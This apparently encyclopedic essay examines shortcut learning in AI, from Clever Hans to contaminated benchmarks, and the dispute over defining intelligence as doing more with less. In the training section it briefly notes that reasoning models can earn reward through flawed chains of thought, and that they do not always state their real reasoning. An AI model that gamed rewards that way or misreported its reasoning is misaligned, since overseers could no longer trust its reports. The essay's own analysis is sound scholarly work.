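# Shortcuts in large language models and the dispute over intelligence as doing more with less

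## What a shortcut is and why test scores are disputed

In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the usual test items but fails when conditions change, because it bypasses what the test was meant to measure. Researchers disagree about how much the high scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on shortcuts and stored knowledge. They also disagree about how to define intelligence. Some define it as doing more with less, so they consider a right answer that took enormous amounts of data and computation weak evidence of intelligence, however reliable the system is.

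Large language models write complex software and have earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved a famous open research problem in mathematics in a single attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026).

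### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. The strengths of the connections between units are the model's parameters, or weights. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, and the company has not revealed the size of its later models.

During training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing. It turns each word into a list of numbers, passes the lists through its layers and produces a probability for every word in its vocabulary. In Mitchell's example, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he …", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. A separate program, the optimizer, then adjusts the weights to make the actual next word slightly more probable. In the usual formulation, it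 lowers −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that word. This quantity is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. Training repeats this process over vast amounts of text, such as web pages, books and video transcripts. To write, the trained model picks a next word according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats these steps.

This procedure does not determine how the model reaches a good prediction. The model can lower its error by memorizing a phrase or by learning a rule of arithmetic. This is one reason well-informed people draw opposite conclusions from the same training. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, argues that good prediction requires an understanding of the world and that these networks acquire one. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote in 2022 that a system trained on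 language alone will never come close to human intelligence.

Developers turn the predictor into a product by training it further on conversations, on following instructions and on the structure of computer programs. They also train it on the preferences of human workers, who compare several responses to the same prompt. A reasoning model is then trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes these as models that "show their working". On problems where a program can check the answer, developers commonly reward chains that end in the right one, so a chain that gets there through bad reasoning can also earn the reward.

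Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items usually scored by the share answered correctly. GSM8K contains more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics. A better score can get a paper into a leading conference, and companies include their best scores when they announce nearly every new model. Farajtabar (2025) complained in *The Illusion of Thinking* that tests of reasoning models mostly count correct final answers on established mathematics and coding benchmarks. Such a count doesn't measure the steps leading to an answer, and the training data has often included the test items.

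### What makes a rule a shortcut

The definition at the head of this section follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which is mainly about networks that classify images and predates today's language models. In its simplest demonstration, the researchers trained a small network on pictures in which every star was at the top right or bottom left and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. But it had learned to label the shapes by their position, so its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing when the researchers changed the positions.

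At least three rules fit those training pictures, since a network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller than the stars). The standard test cannot tell these rules apart, because researchers shuffle their examples at random, train on one part and test on the rest, so an accidental pattern in the training part also appears in the test part. Only data that differ systematically from the training data, called out-of-distribution data, can separate the rules. *A* is accuracy on the ordinary test set, and *A′* is accuracy on the out-of-distribution set. A rule that only fits the training examples has a low *A*, a shortcut has a high *A* and a low *A′*, and the intended solution scores high on both.

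Whether something counts as a shortcut depends on which solution was intended. Geirhos and colleagues grant that this is subjective, although people often have clear expectations about it. If stars always appeared only in those two corners, position would be a good way to find them. So a critic who calls something a shortcut should explain what change in conditions would make it fail.

The network's design matters as well as the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every place in an image, could not have learned the position rule. In 2020 Geirhos and colleagues also argued that larger datasets do not by themselves eliminate shortcuts, because the extra data contains the same misleading regularities, such as cows standing on grass in most photographs of them.

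### A horse and a ruler

Psychologists had met the problem a century earlier. In 1904 a German horse named Hans became famous for answering questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, tell the time and recognise musical notes. Observers at first suspected his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, of a hoax, but Hans could perform when von Osten was away.

In *Clever Hans* (1907), the psychologist Pfungst describes a control in which he compared the horse's answers when the questioner knew the answer with those when nobody present did. When Hans had to tap out numbers printed on cards, he got 98% right in the 42 trials where the questioner knew the number and 8% right in the 49 trials where the questioner did not. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so nobody knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each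 sum, this time knowing the result, he got 29 of 31 right.

Pfungst then looked for the cue. With large blinders on, Hans was right in only 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, against 89% of the 56 in which he could. Hans was watching for head movements that questioners made without knowing it. After posing a problem, they leaned slightly forward, and the horse began to tap. At the right count, they jerked their heads up slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could get any number of taps he wanted by making the same movements on purpose.

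That last step makes the explanation convincing. Hans's inability to add explains only his failures, but the head movements also explain his successes, and they let Pfungst make predictions that could have turned out wrong. Hans did have a remarkable skill, but it was spotting these movements, not arithmetic. Bystanders who did not know what to look for never noticed them, however closely they watched.

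Skin cancer software is a modern example. Fujisawa, Inoue and Nakamura (2019), in *The Possibility of Deep Learning-Based, Computer-Aided Skin Tumor Classifiers*, cite a 2018 finding by Narla and colleagues that image classifiers were more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs with rulers more often showed malignant lesions. The ruler helped predict malignancy in that collection of images, but it would not in a clinic that put a ruler beside every mole. The classifiers based their answers only partly on the ruler, so reliance on a shortcut can be a matter of degree.

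Researchers can measure how much a classifier depends on a shortcut. In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) trained a standard classifier on a public collection of skin lesion images in which coloured calibration patches appeared in 46% of the benign images and none of the malignant ones. They then edited the test images, painting over the patches in benign images with artificial skin and pasting patches into malignant images without covering the lesion. They used the average change in the classifier's predicted probability to measure how much it depended on the patches. The classifier based some of its benign predictions on them, and pasting them into malignant images significantly increased the number of cancers it missed. To correct this, the team also painted out the patches in the training images and retrained the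 classifier.

The problem persists. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a diagnostic system whose developers still had to mask out a ruler in the corner of their images. The paper also cites earlier classifiers that stayed accurate after researchers removed the lesion from the picture.

### Four ways to be right without the ability

Hans and the skin classifiers both used a stray cue. A language model can also answer correctly because it has memorised the item, blended similar items, guessed, or searched.

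A model can memorise test items when its training data contains them or close copies of them, a problem called contamination. Mitchell reports in The Yale Review that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, but much worse on problems published later. Because the decline appeared at every level of difficulty, it is much more likely that the older problems were in the training data than that the newer ones were harder. AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* had raised the suspicion that OpenAI tested the model on material it had trained on. This means that the score on the old problems was too high, and that the score on the new ones is the better estimate of how well GPT-4 could program.

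Approximate retrieval is harder to detect. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati coined the term for cases in which a model answers a question that isn't in its training data by combining similar questions and answers that are, without having the general ability being tested. Mitchell lists it among the reasons test scores overstate ability in her essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a lecture at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For example, a model trained on thousands of problems about two trains leaving different stations may solve a new one by putting its numbers into a familiar pattern. Neither searching the training data for the question's text nor testing the model with different numbers would reveal this. The test would need questions with a different structure. Even then, the distinction is unclear, because people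 also solve new problems by adapting old ones, and nobody has established how different a question must be from everything in the training data before adaptation counts as general ability.

Stray cues occur in text as well as in photographs. BERT, an earlier language model, performed above chance on a test of understanding arguments partly because the word "not" tended to appear in the correct option. After researchers removed such cues from the dataset, its performance dropped to chance.

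Guessing explains some right answers in almost any test. A solver that knows nothing will score 25% on average on multiple-choice questions with four options. A fixed habit can also produce right answers. Hans tended to tap three times under all sorts of conditions, so he was occasionally right when the answer was three. Search is related to guessing but more powerful. If a program has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. To benefit from this, the program needs a reliable way to recognise the right answer among its attempts. This is possible for computer code that must pass a set of tests, but an open-ended essay has no such check.

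Search fits the definition of a shortcut badly. A memorised answer is useless once the question changes, but a search with a good check may work just as well on the new question as on the old one. People who object to search usually object to the number of attempts.

### Performance, competence and two separate questions

All these cases involve the difference between performance, which is what a system scores on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the testers want to measure. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity when it does measure that ability. A test can have construct validity for people but not for machines. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam for lawyers. An employer can learn something from such a score when a person earns it, partly because no person has memorised large portions of the internet.

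Test scores can also understate a model's ability. ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. In 2025 language models did much better on it when they received the grids as rows of numbers than as images. A low score on the images would have reflected the models' vision more than their grasp of the rules.

In 1903 the psychologist Lloyd Morgan advised against crediting an animal with a higher mental process when a lower one would explain its behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues propose that testers likewise not credit machines with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. They add that neural networks may well acquire high-level abilities. The advice works only if testers interpret "adequate" strictly, because otherwise a sceptic could explain away any result. A suspected shortcut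 has to explain the successes and also predict particular failures, as the head movements did for Hans.

Experiments can show whether a given language model takes shortcuts on a given task. Altering test items won't settle whether success through great resources counts as intelligence, because that is mostly a question about what intelligence is. Imagine a model that solves every arithmetic problem under any rewording, after training on more text than a thousand people could read in their lifetimes. It takes no shortcut, but anyone who defines intelligence as doing more with less could still deny that it is intelligent. Conversely, a rule can be very economical and still be a shortcut, like the rule that stars sit at the top right or bottom left.

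## The argument that intelligence means doing more with less

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue in detail that intelligence means doing more with less. David Krakauer is president of the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre where Mitchell also works, and John Krakauer is a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins. They posted the paper in June 2025, and the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A* published it in 2026. They also argue that most claims about "emergent" abilities in language models misuse the word, and that a model could have truly emergent abilities and still lack intelligence.

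### Sudden jumps in test scores

The usage they object to comes from a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In a typical case, accuracy stays near random guessing as models grow, then climbs steeply at a size nobody could have predicted from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, reports that the 2022 paper has been cited more than 5,500 times.

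In a much-repeated example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Yet the models' overall error in predicting text falls smoothly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) attributes the addition figures to 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues.

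Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jump depends on how researchers score the answers. Accuracy gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. If an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*³. Accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of *p* of about 22%, 43% and 93%. So *p* rose steadily, by 21 percentage points when the model's size doubled and by another 50 when it then grew 13-fold. The three figures also can't show how abrupt the change was, because they include no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

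Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens, the chunks of text a model writes, would have to change to correct each answer. On this measure the models improved smoothly. Berti and colleagues object that it is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 needs only one correction although it is wrong by 7,000. They also point to tasks, such as translation between French and English, in which the jump remained when researchers gave partial credit.

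More recent work explains why both sides could find support. Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose results Berti and colleagues summarise, trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on counting and addition, each from a different random starting point. Near the size where the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that failed and a group that succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trains one network at each size may therefore see either a jump or a smooth line by chance. Sun and Wang (2025) examined scores from thousands of published models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. So a jump can be real in one series of models without marking a size at which every model gains the ability.

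### A shorter description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues consider this dispute irrelevant because neither a smooth nor an abrupt accuracy curve can show emergence. In physics, emergence concerns how much detail a description needs. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a complete account would give the position and momentum of each. Engineers instead use fluid dynamics, which works with bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Coarse-graining means replacing many fine details with a few summary variables that still predict what happens.

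The summary variables have to "screen off" the details. This means that someone who knows the summary would not predict any better by learning the details too. If *X* is the full state of the molecules, *M* is the summary calculated from it, and *M′* is the summary a moment later, then

P(*M′* | *M*, *X*) = P(*M′* | *M*).

In practice the equality is often approximate. For example, unemployment and interest rates help economists predict recessions without tracking every person, but the predictions are imperfect. The definition does not require a sudden change.

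CSET's *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes deep learning as inherently emergent because a network's internal properties are hard to predict from its individual parameters. This common usage is nearly the reverse of Krakauer and colleagues', for whom emergence makes a complicated system easier to predict. On their account, a network that nobody can summarise would be a poor example of emergence.

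They list five conditions, and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

- Scaling: adding more of the same parts produces a new organisation that has a short description.
- Criticality: the system's organisation changes rapidly as some control variable changes, as water's does with temperature.
- Compression: the system forms compact internal summaries and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
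- Novel bases: the system develops a small internal "alphabet" whose elements combine to encode the regularities in its input.
- Generalization: capabilities that arise from one task also serve for different tasks.

The list of five conditions is looser than the definition. The condition about generalization, read alone, would let a model qualify by its behaviour, but Krakauer and colleagues insist that behaviour is never enough and that researchers must find the coarse-grained variables inside the network. The conditions make more sense as places to look for a short description than as separate ways to qualify.

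Krakauer and colleagues had singled out an earlier version of the survey by Berti and colleagues as an example of work that misses the point of emergence. In the current version, Berti and colleagues adopt the stricter standard. They ask whether a simple internal circuit accompanies an ability, whether altering the circuit alters the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. By their account, researchers have such evidence for a handful of abilities and have not tested most of the 137.

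### Why training makes emergence harder to establish

A quartz crystal produces a voltage when squeezed, an effect that appears only when many silicon and oxygen atoms bond together. Krakauer and colleagues call such cases "knowledge-out" emergence, because complex behaviour comes from simple parts that follow simple rules. Brains, economies and language models are "knowledge-in" systems. They take in large amounts of structured information from their surroundings, and learning or evolution adjusts their parts individually.

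In a knowledge-in system, an impressive ability may simply be something that training put there. The user of any well-made machine can ignore its atoms, and engineers don't call that emergence. Krakauer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model has taken in so much data that it has an internal counterpart for every detail of the world it deals with, and so needs no compact summary. They add that a program may fail completely until a programmer writes its last loop, so its performance can jump even though nothing has emerged.

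However, training alone cannot disqualify a system, because human brains are knowledge-in systems too. Krakauer and colleagues accept this, and their examples of knowledge-in emergence include bird flocks and the visual filters that form when connected cells maximise the information they share. In each case, researchers can name a local mechanism and the global property it produces. In unpublished work on artificial networks that process images, Guth and Ménard found that the statistical pattern of the weights changed in kind at the size where the error on new data peaked before falling again. Krakauer and colleagues count this as an emergent capability too. They call the evidence for language models provocative but incomplete, including the evidence from a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to form an internal picture of the board.

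### From capability to intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues define emergent intelligence as "the internal use of coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems". A pocket calculator has efficient procedures for many kinds of arithmetic and beats any person at it, but they don't consider it intelligent because it can't draw an analogy between two procedures or adapt one of them to a new purpose. A gifted mathematician is often poor at calculation but does "more with less", explaining more and more phenomena with the same few ideas. A system that needs a new idea for each new phenomenon does "more with more".

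Krakauer and colleagues' main example is the inverse square law. Sound that spreads evenly from a small source with power *P* covers a sphere of area 4π*r*² at distance *r*, so its intensity there is *P*/(4π*r*²). At twice the distance it is a quarter as strong. The forces given by Newton's law of gravity, *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², and the law for electric charges, *F* = *kq*₁*q*₂/*r*², weaken with distance in the same way. A student who knows the law of gravity can get the electrical one by replacing masses with charges, changing the constant and allowing for the fact that like charges repel. This is what they mean by reusing an idea through analogy with minimal modification.

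They add that people can pass on such an idea with a few words or a sketch, whereas copying a skill directly would mean copying the connections between brain cells. People also solve problems with little energy, while language models, they argue, use it very inefficiently. They cite an Anthropic study that found massive complexity behind a model's responses even in simple contexts. They see little reason to expect intelligence from models trained to score well on benchmarks.

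David Krakauer was harsher in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast interview. He said that people confuse knowledge with intelligence and that current models do "less with more". The claim that models do less was debatable in July 2025 and is hard to defend now that they solve open research problems. The criticism that they do more with more still needs an answer.

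The charge that language models do more with more depends on what is counted. Krakauer and colleagues do not say how to count ideas. When they describe a mathematician, they count concepts and ignore the roughly hundred trillion connections in the human brain. When they describe a language model, they point to its vast number of parameters and the complicated internal steps behind each answer. Someone who counted brain connections would conclude that mathematicians also do more with more. A fair comparison would count concepts in both, but that requires a good coarse-grained description of the model, which researchers mostly lack.

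### Whether economy is part of the meaning

Krakauer and colleagues waver on whether economy defines all intelligence or only the human kind. At one point they reserve the word "intelligence" for a general capacity to learn and solve problems quickly, parsimoniously and with minimal energy. Elsewhere they call economy the hallmark of intelligence "for our cognitively limited species". The second wording suggests that people rely on compact ideas because their memories are small and their brains are slow, so a machine without those limits might be intelligent in some other way.

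In a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) measure general intelligence by breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth within each field. As Johnson reports for the University of California, they try to separate what intelligence requires from what humans happen to have because of evolution. They treat speed and efficiency as possible products of general intelligence, not as part of its definition. By their standard, current language models already qualify. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) similarly expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in unfamiliar patterns.

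Economy can mean several things here, and they don't all bear equally on intelligence. If two people can learn the same things and solve the same problems, nobody calls one of them less intelligent for needing twice as much food. Energy use seems to be a fact about the body or the hardware. But people do consider a student less able for needing ten times as many examples as everyone else. Sample efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill, therefore has a stronger claim to be part of intelligence. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, builds a definition of intelligence around it.

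Economy of ideas also matters because a short rule that fits many cases is less likely to fit them by accident than a long list of special cases, so it is more likely to work on the next one. But the short rule can still be wrong, as it was for the network that identified stars by their position in the picture. People seem to value success on new problems, and economy gives them a reason to expect it. Krakauer and colleagues themselves say that every elegant algorithm has a brute-force alternative that also works, and that many problems may require brute force. If a system that uses a lot of resources keeps succeeding on new problems, its resource use is no longer a reason to doubt that it will succeed on the next one.

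### Whether people meet the standard

Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies to Krakauer and colleagues that their standard would exclude most human thinking. He begins with analogy, which people find surprisingly hard. In experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980), participants had to work out how to destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants first read a story about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along separate roads. In one experiment, they read it as part of a memory task, and only 3 of 15 found the solution. In another, 35% to 43% found it without a hint.

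When the researchers told participants to use the story, all of them solved the problem in one experiment, and 76% gave complete or partial solutions in another. Kilov takes the low figures as evidence that people rarely transfer ideas without prompting. But the high figures support the other side, because a single sentence of instruction was often enough for people to reuse an idea in an unfamiliar field. Krakauer and colleagues consider this kind of teaching distinctive of human intelligence.

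Experts do not fare much better in Kilov's account. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than beginners do, but most of this advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, the better players had more trouble adapting. Experienced accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law. Neurologists do poorly at diagnosing heart cases. Kilov concludes that experts usually look flexible because they have already met many variations and have a separate routine for each. In 1998 Garry Kasparov drew 3–3 with an opponent he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier, when both players had computers to handle the tactics. Kilov infers that pattern recognition and rapid calculation accounted for most of Kasparov's superiority, and asks why anyone would deny that this was intelligence.

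Kilov attributes many scientific breakthroughs to trying numerous ideas and keeping the few that work. He compares scientists who make several great discoveries to people who toss a coin 20 times and get at least 15 heads. He says about ten out of 10,000 people would do this by chance. The correct number is about 207, so luck would produce more apparent geniuses than he supposes. His evidence for the comparison is that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their work. This shows that scientists don't get better at producing hits as they go along, but it doesn't show that they all have the same chance of producing one, or that the successful ideas aren't compact.

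Kilov grants that the inverse square law is a real case of doing more with less. But he argues that such cases are rare, so consistency requires people to accept an "archipelago of experts", a machine made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles, as generally intelligent. His evidence counts against requiring every intelligent act to be elegant. It is weaker against a definition based on learning, because it mostly concerns skills that experts have already acquired. A neurologist who misreads a heart case can retrain as a cardiologist, but an archipelago of fixed modules could not handle a problem outside all of them unless it also had some general way to build a new module. Kilov answers that people also move into a new field by accumulating specific knowledge. They do, but they may need much less of it than a machine would, and Kilov does not compare the amounts.

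### Unproven or absent

Krakauer and colleagues call emergent intelligence "as of yet, an unproven feature of LLMs", but they sometimes write as though this meant that models lack it. Failing to find something is good evidence of its absence only if the search would probably have found it. They acknowledge that researchers know relatively little about whether language models contain compact internal structures, so their evidence supports suspending judgement more than it supports denying that models have emergent intelligence.

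Mitchell has since gone further on capabilities, saying in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), a July interview, that AI systems have "emergent computations that are not easy to find, but they're there". She did not thereby concede emergent intelligence, which also requires using such structures efficiently across many problems. A month earlier, in The Yale Review, she had argued that the models' strange errors show that any internal models of the world they have are unlike those of humans. But internal models can differ from ours without being less compact.

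In the interview, the mathematician Steven Strogatz also asked about an AI solution that had joined two areas of mathematics in a new way to solve a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Mitchell called the combination creative but wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried first. She also said she did not know how to talk about transfer, the use of an idea in a new field, when a system has been "trained on everything". A physicist who applies a law of gravity to electric charges has clearly taken an idea from one field and used it in another. Transfer is harder to identify when a model does the same, because its training data may already have covered both fields and many links between them.

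In *The Mimicry Trap*, Gilestro proposes that sceptics about machine intelligence should name a test that someone could run, that they would also apply to people and animals, and that they will not replace once a machine passes it. Krakauer and colleagues largely meet this demand for emergent capability, because researchers can look for coarse-grained variables in a network and check whether those variables control its behaviour. For emergent intelligence, they do not say how broad the range of problems must be, or how few ideas and resources must suffice to solve them. Kilov rejects their conclusion but thinks their view suggests usable measurements, such as sample efficiency and success on new tasks after minimal modification. Krakauer and colleagues have not yet said which results on such measurements would persuade them.

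### Teaching a model with words

Krakauer and colleagues describe an experiment in which people and monkeys learned two sets of pairings between arbitrary symbols, without being told which set applied. After enough trial and error, activity across many cells in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, took on a structure that let the learners infer which set applied. But a spoken explanation could produce the same structure in a person within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that this kind of change through instruction "has yet to be demonstrated in an LLM", which researchers can test more directly than their other claims about models.

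Language models can, however, adapt to instructions without any change to their weights. When a user describes an unfamiliar task or gives a few examples in the prompt, the model can often perform it. Researchers call this in-context learning. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study of it in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of models on 22 tasks. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two of them. Lu and colleagues concluded that many supposedly emergent abilities come from in-context learning. Berti and colleagues caution that much stronger models have appeared since, so the result may not describe current ones.

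Krakauer and colleagues probably meant that nobody had shown an instruction creating a new coarse-grained structure, like the one in the human hippocampus, inside a model. If they meant that words cannot reconfigure a model's behaviour, they were wrong when they wrote it. The model's unchanged weights do not settle whether an instruction can create such a structure, because the brain study measured the activity of cells, not the strength of their connections. The equivalent in a model is its pattern of activity while it processes the prompt.

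Researchers could run much the same experiment on a language model. They would give it the symbol pairings one at a time in a long prompt, with feedback after each guess, and record its internal activity. They would then explain the two contexts to a fresh copy in one sentence and check whether the same structure appeared and whether disrupting it ruined the model's answers. Even if both happened, the model would still differ from a person in how long it kept what it learned. Unless its weights changed, it would lose the explanation once the text was gone from its prompt, while a person can remember one for years.

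## Rival views on whether method and resources matter

If two systems solve exactly the same problems, Krakauer and colleagues would call the one that needs more ideas and effort less intelligent. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about such cases long before language models existed. Some hold that only success counts. Others agree with Krakauer and colleagues that the method matters but care about a different part of it, such as whether the system stores its answers or how much it had to learn from.

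### A machine that looks up every answer

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that people could type in an hour, keeping only those where one party's remarks all make sense. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

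This machine could chat sensibly about anything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and wrote it down.

The list would be enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a 100-word exchange has 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ possible versions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Leaving out the gibberish, which makes up most of the entries, doesn't help much. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. Five of them make a 100-word exchange, which gives 10⁷⁵ entries, and adding a sixth takes the total past the number of atoms. An hour's conversation of about 100 sentences gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries.

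Block replies that his machine only has to be conceivable. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose games look brilliant until someone finds out how he does it.

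Block doesn't think a thinker has to work the way people do. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make enjoyable films, but whose minds work on quite different principles. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent. He denies that his machine is intelligent because its processing is too simple, and he would deny it even if the machine had come together by accident, with no programmers whose thinking it could repeat. He admits that he can't say much about what richer processing consists of. He uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not the sense in which one person is more intelligent than another.

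### What the size of the table shows

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, takes the size of the table more seriously in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). If two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is sure that the other is conscious, then a table of all such conversations is finite, and a computer could in principle use it to play either part. Anyone who claims that no computer could pass the Turing test must therefore base the claim on limits of time, memory or program length.

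With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, each extra word in a conversation makes the lookup table 10,000 times larger. A program that computes its replies could need far less memory. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) describes this as a trade-off in which enough memory reduces the need for computing to a minimum. Aaronson reports an argument that other writers have based on this difference. If a compact, efficient program could hold a human conversation, the natural explanation would be that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. On this view, a limit on resources separates thinking from lookup. Aaronson finds the argument extremely interesting but declines to endorse it. It implies that of two programs with identical behaviour, one could have a mind and the other lack one because of their size.

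The argument does apply to language models. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, come to 2.8 × 10¹² bits. That is too few to store a separate reply to each of 10⁷⁵ short exchanges, so the model must compute its replies from something much more compact. This rules out Block's machine as a description of ChatGPT, but it doesn't rule out approximate retrieval. Block thought that a modest number of stored conversations plus a bag of tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and stop paying attention.

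The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that the definition should exclude systems whose resource needs grow exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the rule would misclassify some systems. If it allows a system to postpone exponential growth long enough to be practical, some trimmed version of his machine may pass. If it forbids such growth altogether, people may fail, since human thinking may also rely on methods that work only on short problems.

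His other counterexample is weaker. He imagines a computer that predicts your replies by calculating the path of every particle in your body. Simulating two hours of conversation takes only twice as many steps as simulating one. Block doubts that this computer would be intelligent, but he grants that his case is incomplete. The simulation would reproduce every process in your brain, including whatever makes you intelligent.

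### How much a system had to learn from

Chollet locates intelligence in learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill at a task says little by itself, because developers can "buy" it with unlimited training data or by programming the solution in. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For a chosen set of tasks,

*I* = average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

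Here *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is how much the tester values reaching it. A curriculum *C* is one possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum covers all such curricula.

The remaining terms use *H*(*S*), the length in bits of the shortest program *S* that solves the task. *H*(*S* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *S* when given *y* as input.

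- Generalization difficulty, *GD*, is *H*(*S* | *S*₀, system) / *H*(*S*), where *S*₀ is the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. It is the share of the solution that neither *S*₀ nor the untrained system supplies.
- Priors, *P*, is [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | system)] / *H*(*S*), the share of the solution that the system contains before training.
- Experience, *E*, adds up the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, and divides the total by *H*(*S*).

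Suppose two systems both score 90% on a task whose solution is 1,000 bits long. Each starts with 200 bits of the solution, the training examples supply another 300, and the system must work out the last 500. So *P* is 0.2 and *GD* is 0.5 for both. System A learns from a single pass through the examples, which makes *E* 0.3. System B learns nothing from the first five passes and everything on the sixth. The same information is new to it every time, so *E* is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8. If *ω*, *θ* and *p*(*C*) are the same for both, we can ignore them. A gets 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1, and B gets 0.5 / (0.2 + 1.8) = 0.25, so A is four times as intelligent as B on this task even though their test scores are equal.

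A third system, which has the whole solution programmed in, and Block's table both have a *GD* of zero and therefore an intelligence of zero, however well they perform.

Chollet's formula penalizes language models less than it may appear to, because it counts only priors and experience that are relevant to the task. Having read a million cookery books, for example, barely lowers a model's measured intelligence when it takes a geometry test. Dividing a model's score by the total size of its training data therefore does not give Chollet's measure. Nobody can calculate that measure, since no general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, so Chollet uses the ARC puzzles as a practical substitute.

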